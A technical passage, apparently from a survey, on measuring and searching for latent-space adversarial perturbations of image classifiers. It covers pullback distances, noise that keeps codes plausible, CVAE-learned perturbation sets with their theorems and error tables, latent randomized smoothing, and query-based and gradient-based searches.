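G is called the pullback metric because it carries the distance between images back into latent space. In the example with singular values 10 and 0.5, G has 100 and 0.25 on its diagonal. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) uses the ratio of the largest value to the smallest, here 400, to describe how consistently latent distance corresponds to distance between images. If the ratio were 1, every short latent step of a given length would change the image by the same amount.

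G changes from one code to the next, so a longer move has to be added up along a path. The pullback distance between two codes, or geodesic distance, is the length of the shortest such path once decoded:

$$d(z_1,z_2) = \min_{\gamma}\int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^{\top}\, G(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)}\;dt$$

where γ runs over the latent paths from z₁ to z₂. This can differ a lot from the straight-line distance between the two images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, illustrate their set-up with a decoder that turns a single number z into a point on a circle, D(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz). Moving from z = 0 to z = 0.5 takes the "image" halfway round, which is 3.14 along the circle but only 2 in a straight line. At z = 1 it is back where it started. The two codes decode to the same image, yet their pullback distance is 6.28.

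The other common tool is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

$$\|D(z+v)-D(z)\| \le L\,\|v\|$$

holds for all codes and steps. With L, the tester can be sure that a latent radius r never changes the image by more than Lr. For the circle, L is 2π.

This bound gives only a maximum for the change in the image. The actual change can be zero, as it is for a latent step of 1 on the circle. Because L has to cover the fastest direction at the worst code, the bound greatly overstates the change in most other directions. If L were 10 in the two-number example, the bound for a latent step of 0.1 would be 1.0 in every direction, twenty times the actual change in the slow direction. Fawzi and colleagues use a more flexible version of this bound, in which the limit need not be proportional to the step, to derive a ceiling on the robustness of any classifier. To get numbers for a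 real decoder, they had to estimate the limit from samples and require it to hold only with high probability. Even so, they consider it conservative.

### Neither set contains the other

A decoder with 511 inputs can reach at most a 511-dimensional set of images. The set has all 511 dimensions under the usual conditions that the decoder is smooth and its Jacobian J does not completely flatten any latent direction (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*). If J does flatten some directions, the set has fewer dimensions. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) estimates the number of dimensions by counting the singular values that are clearly above zero, and finds more of them in models trained with more weight on reconstruction.

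Colour images of 128 by 128 pixels have 49,152 dimensions, so the decodable images make up an extremely thin part of any pixel ball. Suppose someone adds random pixel noise to D(z). Near D(z), the decoder can change the image in only 511 independent directions, which on average account for 511/49,152, or about 1%, of the noise's squared length. Even the best short latent step would fail to reproduce about 99.5% of the noise's length. Increasing the latent radius r doesn't fix this, because it only extends the set of decoded images along the same thin surface.

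Even with fewer latent dimensions than pixels, a decoder could in principle come close to every noisy image, just as a long enough curve, folded back and forth, can pass close to every point in a square. The large reconstruction errors of the PIONEER models suggest that they do not. Adversarial noise isn't random, but Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks moved images almost perpendicular to the manifold, the direction in which a decoder is least able to reproduce changes. A classifier that passes a latent test may therefore still be very easy to fool with pixel noise.

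This gap is smaller for current autoencoders with larger codes. When the code has one number for every 12 pixel values, the same calculation gives 8% of the squared length of random noise instead of 1%. Latent tests in such a space can include more fine pixel detail.

The pixel ball also leaves out much of the latent set. In the two-number example, a latent radius of 0.1 allows an image change of 1.0, so a pixel ball of radius 0.5 misses the ends of the ellipse. The L-infinity norm is even stricter, since shifting a sharp edge by one pixel can exceed any usual budget. Stutz and colleagues report that on-manifold attacks usually change the image more than pixel attacks do, although the changed images still look close to the original.

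Even among images the decoder can produce, neither the pixel ball nor the latent ball contains the other. A pixel ball of radius 0.1 allows a latent step of up to 0.01 along the fast direction and 0.2 along the slow one. A latent ball of radius 0.1 allows a step of up to 0.1 along both, which is more than the pixel ball allows in the fast direction and less in the slow one.

Fawzi and colleagues generated images with a GAN trained on CIFAR10, using codes of 100 numbers, and measured three distances from each image to the nearest change in the classifier's answer. The first is the distance in latent space. The second is the pixel distance to the nearest image the GAN can generate that the classifier labels differently, and the third is the pixel distance to the nearest such image of any kind. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change class, as a fraction of the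 typical length of a code (first column) or of an image (other two columns).

| Classifier | Latent distance | Pixel distance, decodable images only | Pixel distance, any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet trained on PGD examples | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

For the first two networks, the nearest error among decodable images is 20 to 30 times as far away as the nearest error of any kind, as expected if the decoder cannot produce the most damaging pixel changes. Training on PGD examples multiplied the last column by ten but raised the latent distance by only a fifth. The networks are old and the generator is weak, but these results show that one distance may be a poor predictor of another.

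### Noise that keeps the codes plausible

So far r could be any number. Buzhinsky and colleagues give the latent norm a meaning by considering which changes to a code are likely under random noise. They want noise that leaves the overall distribution of codes unchanged, vanishes as its magnitude e approaches zero, and replaces the code with a new random one when e is very large.

Simply adding noise fails the first condition. If each coordinate of the code z has mean 0 and variance 1, and d is independent standard Gaussian noise, then each coordinate of z + e d has variance 1 + e². Dividing by the square root of that brings the variance back to 1:

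$$z' = \frac{z + e\,d}{\sqrt{1+e^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z'_j) = \frac{1+e^2}{1+e^2} = 1$$

The sum of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so z′ has exactly the distribution of the prior, provided that z did.

The division keeps the code's norm in the range the decoder was trained on. A standard Gaussian code with n numbers nearly always has a norm close to √n. For n = 511, the norm is about 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With e = 0.5 and no division, the typical norm would rise to 25.3, nearly four standard deviations higher.

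For a given image, the division means that the original code shrinks before the noise comes in. The remaining part is z/√(1 + e²), and the noise has standard deviation e/√(1 + e²) in each coordinate. Buzhinsky and colleagues show examples at four magnitudes. For codes of 511 numbers, the formula gives:

| e | Shrinkage of the original code | Norm after shrinking | Typical norm of the added noise |
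|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0% | 21.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.75 | 20.0% | 18.1 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 29.3% | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The noise is nearly perpendicular to the code because the latent space has so many dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the last two columns therefore add up to about 22.6² in each row.

From this noise, Buzhinsky and colleagues define local latent noise accuracy (LLNA), the probability that the classifier gives the right label to a noisy version of one image's code after decoding:

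$$\mathrm{LLNA}(f,e,x,y) = \Pr_{d\sim N(0,I)}\left[f\!\left(D_y\!\left(\frac{E_y(x)+e\,d}{\sqrt{1+e^2}}\right)\right)=y\right]$$

The tester estimates LLNA by drawing many samples of d and calculating the percentage classified correctly. For one male face in CelebA, the non-robust network mislabelled even the reconstruction without added noise, but its LLNA at e = 0.5 was 82.5%, compared with 92.0% for the noise-trained network. A score based on the distance to the nearest error would be zero for the non-robust network on this image, whereas LLNA shows that it classifies most of the neighbouring images correctly. Buzhinsky and colleagues found random noise a very inefficient way to find errors and treat LLNA as a measure of how stable a prediction is.

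LLNA is informative only for individual images. If the encoder's codes follow the prior, the noisy codes do too, so the average LLNA over all images equals the accuracy on randomly generated images (LGA) for any value of e.

### From likelihood to a radius

To go from random noise to an adversarial search, Buzhinsky and colleagues let the adversary choose the perturbation v but require it to be likely enough under the noise distribution. The logarithm of the Gaussian density of v is

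$$\log p(v) = c - \frac{1+e^2}{2e^2}\,\|v\|_2^2$$

where c does not depend on v. The density falls as the L2 norm rises, so requiring a minimum density is the same as setting a maximum L2 norm. This is a better reason for choosing a ball than convenience alone. They note that noise with a Laplace distribution would give an L1 limit, but adding it would not preserve the distribution of the codes.

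The reported norm is the L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the latent dimension, so a typical code has a scaled norm of 1. On CelebA with e = 0.5, the smallest latent perturbations that fooled the non-robust network had an average scaled norm of 0.0972. In 511 dimensions this is an L2 norm of 0.0972 × 22.6 ≈ 2.2, or about a tenth of the length of a typical code.

Calling a short perturbation "likely" can mislead. At e = 0.5, random noise has a typical norm of 10.1, and practically none of it has a norm as small as 2.2. Probability density is highest at the centre, but the volume nearby is so small that random noise almost never falls there. The radius therefore ranks perturbations by density, not by how often changes of that size occur. Buzhinsky and colleagues also caution that a likely code does not necessarily produce a likely image.

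A second difficulty is that v is measured from the shrunk code, not the original, so its length leaves out the shrinkage. At e = 0.5, the shrinkage alone moves a CelebA code by 10.6% of 22.6, or 2.4, which is more than the average adversarial perturbation of 2.2. If the two moves are perpendicular, the adversarial code lies about 3.2 from the original. At e = 1, the shrinkage moves the code by 6.6, while the average perturbation drops to about 2.

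Random noise restores the length that shrinking removes from a code, but an adversarial perturbation is usually too short to do this. The search therefore covers codes that are shorter than normal. PIONEER was trained only on codes of one fixed length, but Buzhinsky and colleagues found that its decoder still worked well on shrunk codes. Shrinking softened prominent features, but even at e = 1 the images stayed close to the reconstructions. The team prefers the stronger shrinkage of e = 1 on CelebA because about half of the perturbed images at e = 0.5 had visible artefacts. A latent radius means little unless the tester also reports e and the starting point.

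### Why radii from two autoencoders are not comparable

Scaled norms aren't comparable across datasets, because the distances come from different latent spaces. On MNIST, where the codes have 64 numbers, the average smallest perturbation for the non-robust network had a scaled norm of 0.33 at e = 0.5, more than three times the CelebA figure. In ordinary L2 norm, the averages are nearly the same, at 2.6 for MNIST and 2.2 for CelebA. Neither norm shows whether the digit classifier is more robust than the face classifier.

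Multiplying every code by 10 and having the decoder first divide by 10 leaves every reconstruction, every possible image and the classifier unchanged, but it makes the classifier's latent radius ten times as large. A standard Gaussian prior rules out this rescaling because it fixes the spread of the codes. An autoencoder whose training puts little weight on the prior has no fixed scale.

Fixing the prior does not fix the distances between codes. For example, suppose each code has two numbers, and each point is rotated about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, with no rotation at distance 1 and half a turn at distance 2. This preserves area and each point's distance from the origin, so a standard Gaussian remains a standard Gaussian. But the codes (1, 0) and (2, 0), which were 1 apart, become (1, 0) and (−2, 0), which are 3 apart. If the decoder first undoes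 the rotation, it generates the same images with the same probabilities as before.

*Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Ordinary latent distances are unique only if the set of decodable images is flat, meaning it can be unrolled without stretching, like a sheet of paper. If the set is curved, which codes are close can differ between two equally good models of the same data. The bending can also be uneven, lengthening distances in one region and shortening them in another, so no single conversion factor corrects it.

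Buzhinsky and colleagues remove this ambiguity within each dataset by using the same autoencoder for every classifier. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), which reports latent L2 budgets and certified latent radii, similarly uses one generator to produce perturbations for several kinds of classifier. In one of its settings, the certified radii are 0.1145 for a standard network and 0.1178 for one that first predicts human-readable attributes. These two figures are comparable with each other, but not with the 0.0972 from CelebA.

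Even when classifiers share an autoencoder, their robustness ranking can depend on the autoencoder's geometry. In the earlier example with singular values 10 and 0.5, classifier A's nearest error might be 0.1 away along the fast direction and classifier B's 0.2 away along the slow one. B is then more robust by latent distance, but A is more robust by pixel distance because its error requires an image change of 1.0, compared with 0.1 for B. Class-specific autoencoders add a smaller complication, because an average over male and female faces combines distances from two latent spaces, and the more stretched space counts for more.

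### Three proposed remedies

**Pullback distance** measures lengths after decoding, so it does not change when someone rescales or bends the codes. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) describes defining measurements on the images instead of the codes as the classic solution to this problem. Syrota and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any two models with the same distribution of images agree on these distances.

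Syrota and colleagues tested whether pullback distances vary less between trained models than ordinary latent distances do. They trained 30 models from different random starting points on three MNIST digits, and 30 more on CelebA, and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each model. Relative to their average, pullback distances varied less on both datasets. The reported p-value of 1.00 looks odd because the test used the claim they favour as the null hypothesis, so the p-value alone does not support that claim. However, the t-statistics (−8.64 and −22.33) are large enough in magnitude that the usual test, with the claim as the alternative hypothesis, would have given a clear result.

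The proof requires the two models to produce exactly the same set of images, which separately built autoencoders will not do. It also requires that no two codes decode to the same image, which ordinary VAEs do not guarantee. The CelebA result suggests that pullback distances remain more stable anyway. They are also slow to compute, since each distance requires its own search for the shortest path. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) calls computing all the singular values intractable for large latent spaces and estimates only the largest. Wang and Ponce found that the fast directions are similar across different codes, especially in BigGAN, so one average matrix for the whole space might work as a shortcut.

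A more basic objection for robustness testing is that measuring pullback distance from the pixels turns the latent test into a pixel test restricted to images the decoder can produce, with a strictly weaker adversary. A straight line is never longer than another path between the same two points, so every image within pullback distance r of D(z) is also within L2 pixel distance r of it. Zaher and colleagues object that such a metric inherits the faults of pixel distance, which matches human perception poorly.

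Syrota and colleagues reply that they use pixel distance only for infinitesimally small steps. This helps in some cases. For example, if a white line one pixel wide and 28 tall moves sideways on a black background, the L2 distance between the old and new images is 7.5 whether the line moves one pixel or five, since the old and new lines don't overlap in either case. If the decoder moves the line by fading it from each position to the next, the path length is 7.5 for the one-pixel shift and 37 for the five-pixel shift. So pullback distance distinguishes small shifts from large ones, but it is still high for a one-pixel shift.

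Wang and Ponce replace pixel distance with LPIPS, a perceptual distance, and keep the rest of the construction the same. This should make the radius better match what people see. But Zaher and colleagues point out that features from an ordinary classifier are easy to fool, so a metric built on them can be wrong in the directions an attack uses. If a barely visible change misleads both the classifier and the network behind the metric, the metric may count the change as large and exclude it from the perturbation set, so the robustness test would miss that failure.

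Zaher and colleagues instead take features from several layers of a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and weight each layer by the inverse of its size so that large layers don't dominate. This gave better results than the earlier metrics in their experiments on three datasets. But they were looking for counterfactual explanations, which are recognisable changes that show what would alter a classifier's output, and they count an on-manifold adversarial example as a failure. A robustness test is meant to find exactly those examples, so these results don't establish that the metric suits that purpose.

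Reporting the pixel change as well takes by far the least work of the options, because the tester already has both images. When Buzhinsky and colleagues did this, they found that on CelebA and LSUN the noise-trained networks did not need larger latent perturbations than the others, but the perturbations that fooled them changed the image more in both L1 and L2 norm. The tester should measure this change from the decoded starting code, since measuring from the original photograph would add the much larger reconstruction error.

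The pixel change still depends on the latent geometry, because that geometry determines which error the search finds first. It also has the faults common to all pixel norms. However, someone using another autoencoder can measure it in the same units.

Two simpler practices would solve less of the problem. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares distances inside different classifiers and divides each by a typical distance between clean points in the same network. Applied to latent codes, this would correct for a uniform rescaling of the latent space but not for bending. Two random codes of 511 numbers are about 32 apart, so the CelebA perturbation of 2.2 would become 0.07. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends that pixel tests report the share of images still classified correctly at every perturbation size. With a latent version of this curve,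 the tester would not have to choose r, but the horizontal axis would still be in the units of one particular autoencoder.

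## Learning the allowed changes from paired images

Even with a good measure of latent distance, the tester has to decide which changes a classifier should tolerate. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn these changes from pairs of images (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room in different light. A generative model trained on these pairs learns to make similar changes to other images. This method doesn't require a formula for the change, but it does require collecting the pairs.

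### A decoder that also receives the original image

An ordinary decoder has to rebuild the whole image from its latent code, and it loses detail in the process. Wong and Kolter's decoder, g, receives the original image x as well as the code z, so the code only has to describe the change. They report that this avoids the blur typical of VAEs. The perturbation set contains everything the decoder can make out of x from a ball of codes:

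$$S(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here ε is a latent radius, not a limit on pixel changes.

The model is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which is a VAE whose networks all receive an extra input, in this case x. The encoder sees both images and outputs a mean μ(x, x̃) and a spread σ(x, x̃) for the code of the change. A prior network sees only x and outputs μ(x) and σ(x), which describe the codes of the changes that x is likely to undergo. Training maximises

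$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x|z,x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z|\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big]$$

where q is the encoder's distribution and p(z|x) is the prior network's. These are the two terms of the ordinary VAE loss with the sign reversed, except that training now pulls the codes towards the prior network's prediction, which is all the tester has for a new image with no changed version.

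The prior network also scales and shifts the ball. Wong and Kolter take a standard ball of vectors u, multiply each coordinate by σ(x) and add μ(x):

$$S(x) = \{\, g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\ x) : \|u\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Suppose the code has two coordinates, with μ(x) = (1, 0), σ(x) = (0.5, 2) and ε = 2. The first coordinate can range from 0 to 2 and the second from −4 to 4, so the ball becomes an ellipse. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that, because of this scaling, the same ε allows different amounts of change for different images and different models.

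Wong and Kolter choose ε by encoding a held-out set of pairs and taking the smallest radius that contains every mean code, measured in the coordinates of u. A single unusual pair can therefore determine the radius for all images. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the radius was 28, although three quarters of the codes lay within 10.2.

### Two tests of a learned set

A learned set might miss the changes it was supposed to capture, so Wong and Kolter define two properties that anyone can check on held-out pairs. A set has the **necessary subset** property if at least one of its members lies close to the real changed image:

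$$\min_{x'\in S(x)} d(x',\tilde x) \le \delta$$

where d is a distance such as the mean squared pixel error. The tester searches for the best member with PGD, so the reported error is an upper limit. This property matters for adversarial tests, because an attack can't find a failure that the set leaves out.

**Sufficient likelihood** requires the real changed image to be reasonably probable when codes come at random from the prior, cut off at radius ε:

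$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\epsilon}\big[p(\tilde x|z,x)\big] \ge \delta$$

This matters more for data augmentation, where a developer trains a classifier on random members of the set.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 links CVAE training to the necessary subset property. It assumes that training has already succeeded to a stated degree. For a given pair, the reconstruction term must be at least R, and the KL divergence in each latent coordinate i must be at most K_i/2. The decoder's output distribution is a Gaussian with unit variance, so the first condition limits the average squared error of the decoded images to A = −2R − m log(2π), where m is the number of pixel values. The theorem then says that some code satisfies both

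$$\|u\|_2 \le Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|g(z,x)-\tilde x\|_2^2 \le \frac{A}{1-\alpha}$$

Here r is the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard Gaussian, and B depends on the K_i.

The proof first shows that at least one code near the encoder's mean has an error of at most A/(1 − α). Codes within r of that mean, measured in units of the encoder's spread, have a total probability of 1 − α. If all of them had larger errors, the average error would exceed A. The proof then bounds this code's distance from the centre of the prior network's ball. The limits on the KL divergence keep the encoder's spread within B times the prior's and its mean within √ΣK_i of the prior's mean. Adding the code's distance from the encoder's mean to the distance between the two means gives the bound.

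For CIFAR-10, the guarantee doesn't cover the ball used in the experiments. The average KL divergence was 69.3, which makes √ΣK_i about 11.8. The latent space has about 500 dimensions, so a ball containing half the probability has a radius of about 22.5. The theorem therefore requires a radius of at least 34 for a typical pair, but the experiments used 28. Accepting an error bound 50 times looser would only reduce the required radius to about 33.

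Wong and Kolter also note that the error bound tends to zero and the radius to r as training approaches its theoretical limits, though real VAEs may never reach those limits. No model could reach them with several different changes per image, because if every K_i were zero, the encoder would give the same distribution of codes for fog as for blur, and the decoder could not reproduce both exactly.

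Theorem 2 bounds the average error of random members of the set, and thereby the likelihood. Its bound is larger than the one in Theorem 1 by a factor that grows exponentially with the K_i and r. The measured errors are therefore better evidence for a particular set than either theorem.

### Measured errors

Wong and Kolter trained CVAEs on three kinds of change. For MNIST, they rotated, resized and moved the digits, a combination they call rotation, translation and skew. For CIFAR-10, they used twelve standard corruptions, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at the highest severity. The third kind was a change in lighting, for which they used a dataset of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

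| Change | Radius ε | Error of the best member found | Average error of a random member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST rotation, translation and skew | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The error of 0.11 does not mean that the model learned rotations worse than fog, because a slight shift of a thin stroke produces a larger squared error than a slightly wrong level of fog. The pixel scales probably differ too, since some of the MNIST errors are above 1, which is impossible if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Dividing each error by the error of leaving the image unchanged would give a fairer comparison, but Wong and Kolter do not report that error.

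Comparing the best member with a random one on the same data avoids the problem of units. In all three rows, the best member is at least about five times as close as the random one. In another experiment, with L-infinity noise of radius 0.3 on MNIST, the search reduced the error only from 0.32 to between 0.25 and 0.27. The CVAE captured changes with a simple structure far better than arbitrary pixel noise.

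The method may not need many examples per image. On MNIST, a model trained on one changed version of each digit had about the same approximation error as one trained on a new version every time. The choice of pairs made more difference on CIFAR-10, where pairing each clean image with a corrupted one gave an average KL divergence of 69, compared with 183 when both images were corrupted. But training on clean-to-corrupted pairs does not require the set to contain the unchanged image, so even the centre of the ball may decode to a corrupted image.

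### Training classifiers on the learned set

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained classifiers on the corrupted images, on random members of the learned set, and on the worst members that PGD found in latent space. They tested the classifiers on the twelve corruptions, on three others that were not used to train the CVAE or the classifiers, and against PGD within three latent radii, which contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes of real corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

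| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | PGD, ε = 2.7 | PGD, ε = 3.9 | PGD, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random members of the set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst members found | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
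| L-infinity pixel attacks | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Accuracy on the unseen corruptions is the strongest evidence that the learned set is useful, because the CVAE did not produce them. It rises from 85.0% to 89.6% when random members of the set replace the corrupted training images. Searching for the worst members adds only another 0.3 points. The search helps much more in the last three columns, but the same CVAE produces both the training and test images for those, which favours the classifier trained on the worst members.

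The latent radius also has a clearer meaning here than in an ordinary autoencoder, because different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre. A radius of 5 includes the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog.

In the lighting experiments, the network under test labels the material at each pixel instead of assigning one class to the image. When trained on the real photographs, it had an accuracy of 27.1% at the full radius of 17. Adversarial training raised this to 35.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

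### Certificates from noise in the code

PGD may miss failures, so Wong and Kolter also use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and takes the most common answer. They add the noise to the latent code instead of the pixels. If the noise has standard deviation s in each coordinate and the leading class has a true share of at least p, the answer can't change within a latent radius of

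$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. They estimate p from 10,000 samples, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate for each image. Even if all 10,000 answers agree, p is only certain to be about 0.9993, so R can't exceed 3.2s.

With s = 1.22, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 2.7 on 66.1% of test images, and at 3.9 on 15.3%. With s = 3.19, certified accuracy at 3.9 rose to 39.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 86.7%. The reported certified accuracy at 2.7 for this noise level is also 86.7%, which may be a mistake, since it would require every correctly classified image to be certified. No image was certified at 10.2. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise reaches too far out in latent space, and give its typical norm as 23. With about 500 coordinates and s = 3.19, the norm should be nearer 71, far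 outside the learned ball. For lighting, 12.4% of pixels had a correct, certified label at the radius containing half the codes.

These certificates cover less than pixel certificates. Adding noise to an attacked image x + δ is the same as adding shifted noise to x, so a pixel certificate for x applies even when the classifier receives only the attacked image. With a learned decoder, making two changes in a row is generally different from making one larger change to the original. The latent certificate therefore holds when the system still has x and the attacker shifts its code, but not automatically when the system receives only the changed image x̃. *GSmooth* (2022) handles image changes with this property by fitting a surrogate network to them, and proves its bound for the surrogate.

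### Covering real changes without excluding wrong ones

Neither property rules out implausible images. A set containing every possible image would pass the necessary subset test with zero error. Sufficient likelihood is somewhat stricter, because assigning probability to wrong images leaves less for real ones. But it is an average, so a few bad images in the set hardly affect it, and an adversarial search will look for those images.

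Wong and Kolter show this with an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike at the centre, with height a and base width 2/a². At a = 100, the largest error is 100, but the average under a standard Gaussian is only about 0.004. Increasing a lowers the average further, so CVAE training is not guaranteed to remove the spike.

Wong and Kolter also measure the largest distance from a real changed image to any member of the learned set that PGD can find. For CIFAR-10 this was 0.17, more than 30 times the error of the best member. A large value can mean that the set contains wrong images or only that its correct images vary widely, and the measure can't distinguish the two. For example, a correct set of rotations contains digits turned 45 degrees in opposite directions, which differ greatly in pixels. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, so that the test doesn't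 leave out attacks.

The lighting experiments show a drawback of this choice. At the full radius, the search began to produce images with dark shadows that hid objects, so some of the errors at ε = 17 may come from images that no network could label correctly. Wu and colleagues, who use CVAE sets in formal verification, accept that their guarantee depends on the quality of the generative model. They propose examining each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generative model failed.

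A tester could also use examples to check what S(x) excludes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) judges measures of image change by whether they separate 150 common corruptions from the differences between images of different classes. A similar test for S(x) would check that the set reaches the real changes of x and excludes images of other classes. It would still fail to detect members of the set that show no recognisable object.

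### Methods that need no pairs

Pairs are easy to make for artificial corruptions but hard to collect for weather or ageing. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, avoid the need for pairs by using StyleGAN, an image generator whose codes control coarse features such as pose separately from fine ones such as colour. They keep the coarse part of an image's code and search only over the fine part, assuming that the fine part does not affect the label. On CelebA, this raised accuracy at recognising smiles from 90.22% to 92.29%, while random changes to the fine part gave 90.36%. The assumption is reasonable for smiles but would fail for hair colour. Wong and Kolter object that it isn't obvious which changes a set defined this way will capture.

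Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generative model to make images from one collection, such as road signs in clear weather, look as if they came from another, such as road signs in snow. The same sign does not have to appear in both. With a generative model trained on light snow, their classifier reached 70.7% accuracy in the heaviest snow, compared with 60.9% for a classifier trained directly on labelled images of both clear weather and light snow. Matching two collections as a whole does not by itself ensure that each sign keeps its meaning, since a model could turn stop signs into snowy speed limit signs and vice versa. Paired images give direct evidence of what the output for each input should be. The architecture Robey and colleagues use is designed to preserve an image's content, but they acknowledge that nothing guarantees realistic results.

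*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the approach of Robey and colleagues again in its part on robustness to distribution shifts. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead bases its certificates on the structure of an existing latent space. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains a network to generate perturbations that raise the classifier's loss, without fitting these perturbations to observed changes.

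## How latent perturbations are searched for

After choosing a latent space and a distance limit, the tester must find codes that decode to misclassified images. Formal verification can cover every code in a region but takes far more computation, so most tests use a search that tries only some of the codes. Some searches use only the classifier's outputs, while others also use its gradients.

### Searches that only query the classifier

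The iterative stochastic search of Zhao and colleagues needs a generator, an inverter and a classifier that returns labels. It also works on classifiers that have no gradients, such as random forests. For an image x, it goes as follows:

1. Record the classifier's answer f(x) and invert the image to get its code z. Set r to 0.
2. Draw N random codes at distances between r and r + Δr from z.
3. Decode them all and classify the results.
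4. If every answer equals f(x), raise r by Δr and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the closest code that changed the answer.

With their settings of N = 5,000 and Δr = 0.01, the search is slow. For LeNet, a small digit classifier, they found an average distance of 1.61. Reaching that distance takes 161 rounds, or about 800,000 decoded images for a single digit.

The faster version of the search starts by sampling from a wide range of distances. If a sample changes the classifier's answer, its distance becomes the new outer limit. If none does, the inner limit moves halfway towards the outer one. Once the two limits nearly meet, the search samples from thin shells successively closer in, and stops after a set number of shells in which no sample changes the answer. It took about a quarter as long as the original version and gave similar results.

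The distance either version returns is an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the classifier, and this limit gets looser as the number of latent dimensions grows. Suppose the classifier's answer changes at a flat boundary at distance d from z. With 64 latent dimensions, as in the MNIST generator, about 1 in 90,000 points at distance 2d lie beyond the boundary, so 5,000 samples have about a 5% chance of including one. With 511 dimensions, the same number of samples has that chance only at a distance of about 5.3d. Random sampling will therefore usually miss the nearest failure and return one much further away.

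An inaccurate inverter causes a different error by starting the search at the wrong point in latent space. Zhao and colleagues got better adversarial examples by further adjusting the inverter's code while keeping the generator fixed.

Evolutionary search makes better use of its queries by building new codes from the most promising ones so far. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, combine it with a GAN that generates images of a requested class. They start from 50 random codes for MNIST or 100 for CIFAR-10. In each of 400 generations, the search selects good codes as parents, swaps stretches of numbers between them, adds Gaussian noise to some of the numbers and keeps the best results. The more successful of their two scoring rules is

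$$F(z) = 1 - (p_1 - p_2) + 1 - p_k$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and p_k is its probability for the requested class. This rule doesn't quite reward errors. If the classifier gives the right class 0.50 and another class 0.49, the code scores 1.49. If it gives one wrong class 0.99 and another 0.01, the code scores only 1.02, even though the classifier is confidently wrong.

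On MNIST, the evolutionary search produced 523,273 misclassified images, while a local search with restarts produced 410,017 with the same number of evaluations. These counts don't show how many kinds of failure there are, because the search saves every image it generates and many of the codes are closely related. The totals varied widely by digit, from 1,698 for 9 to 108,399 for 3. Because the search starts from random codes instead of photographs, it doesn't measure how far a failure is from a real image. The scoring rule also has no penalty for codes that are improbable under the prior, so repeated mutation may lead to regions of the latent space where the decoder works badly.

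If the tester has one code that the classifier gets right and another that it gets wrong, a binary search can find a boundary between them. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the classifier's answer changes and repeats, so ten queries narrow the interval about a thousandfold. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds a boundary point this way and searches from there along semicircles.

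That method also adds the reconstruction residual, x − D(E(x)), back to its decoded images. With no latent change, the result is exactly x, so encoding and decoding alone cannot cause an error. But the altered images are no longer pure decoder outputs. If the decoder moves an edge, the residual still contains fine detail from the edge's old position.

### Gradient search through the decoder

Buzhinsky and colleagues use a form of PGD that follows gradients through both the classifier and the decoder. The encoder doesn't need gradients, since the search uses it only once, to find the starting code. Their search minimises the margin between the right class and its strongest rival:

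$$O(v) = s_y(v) - \max_{j\neq y} s_j(v)$$

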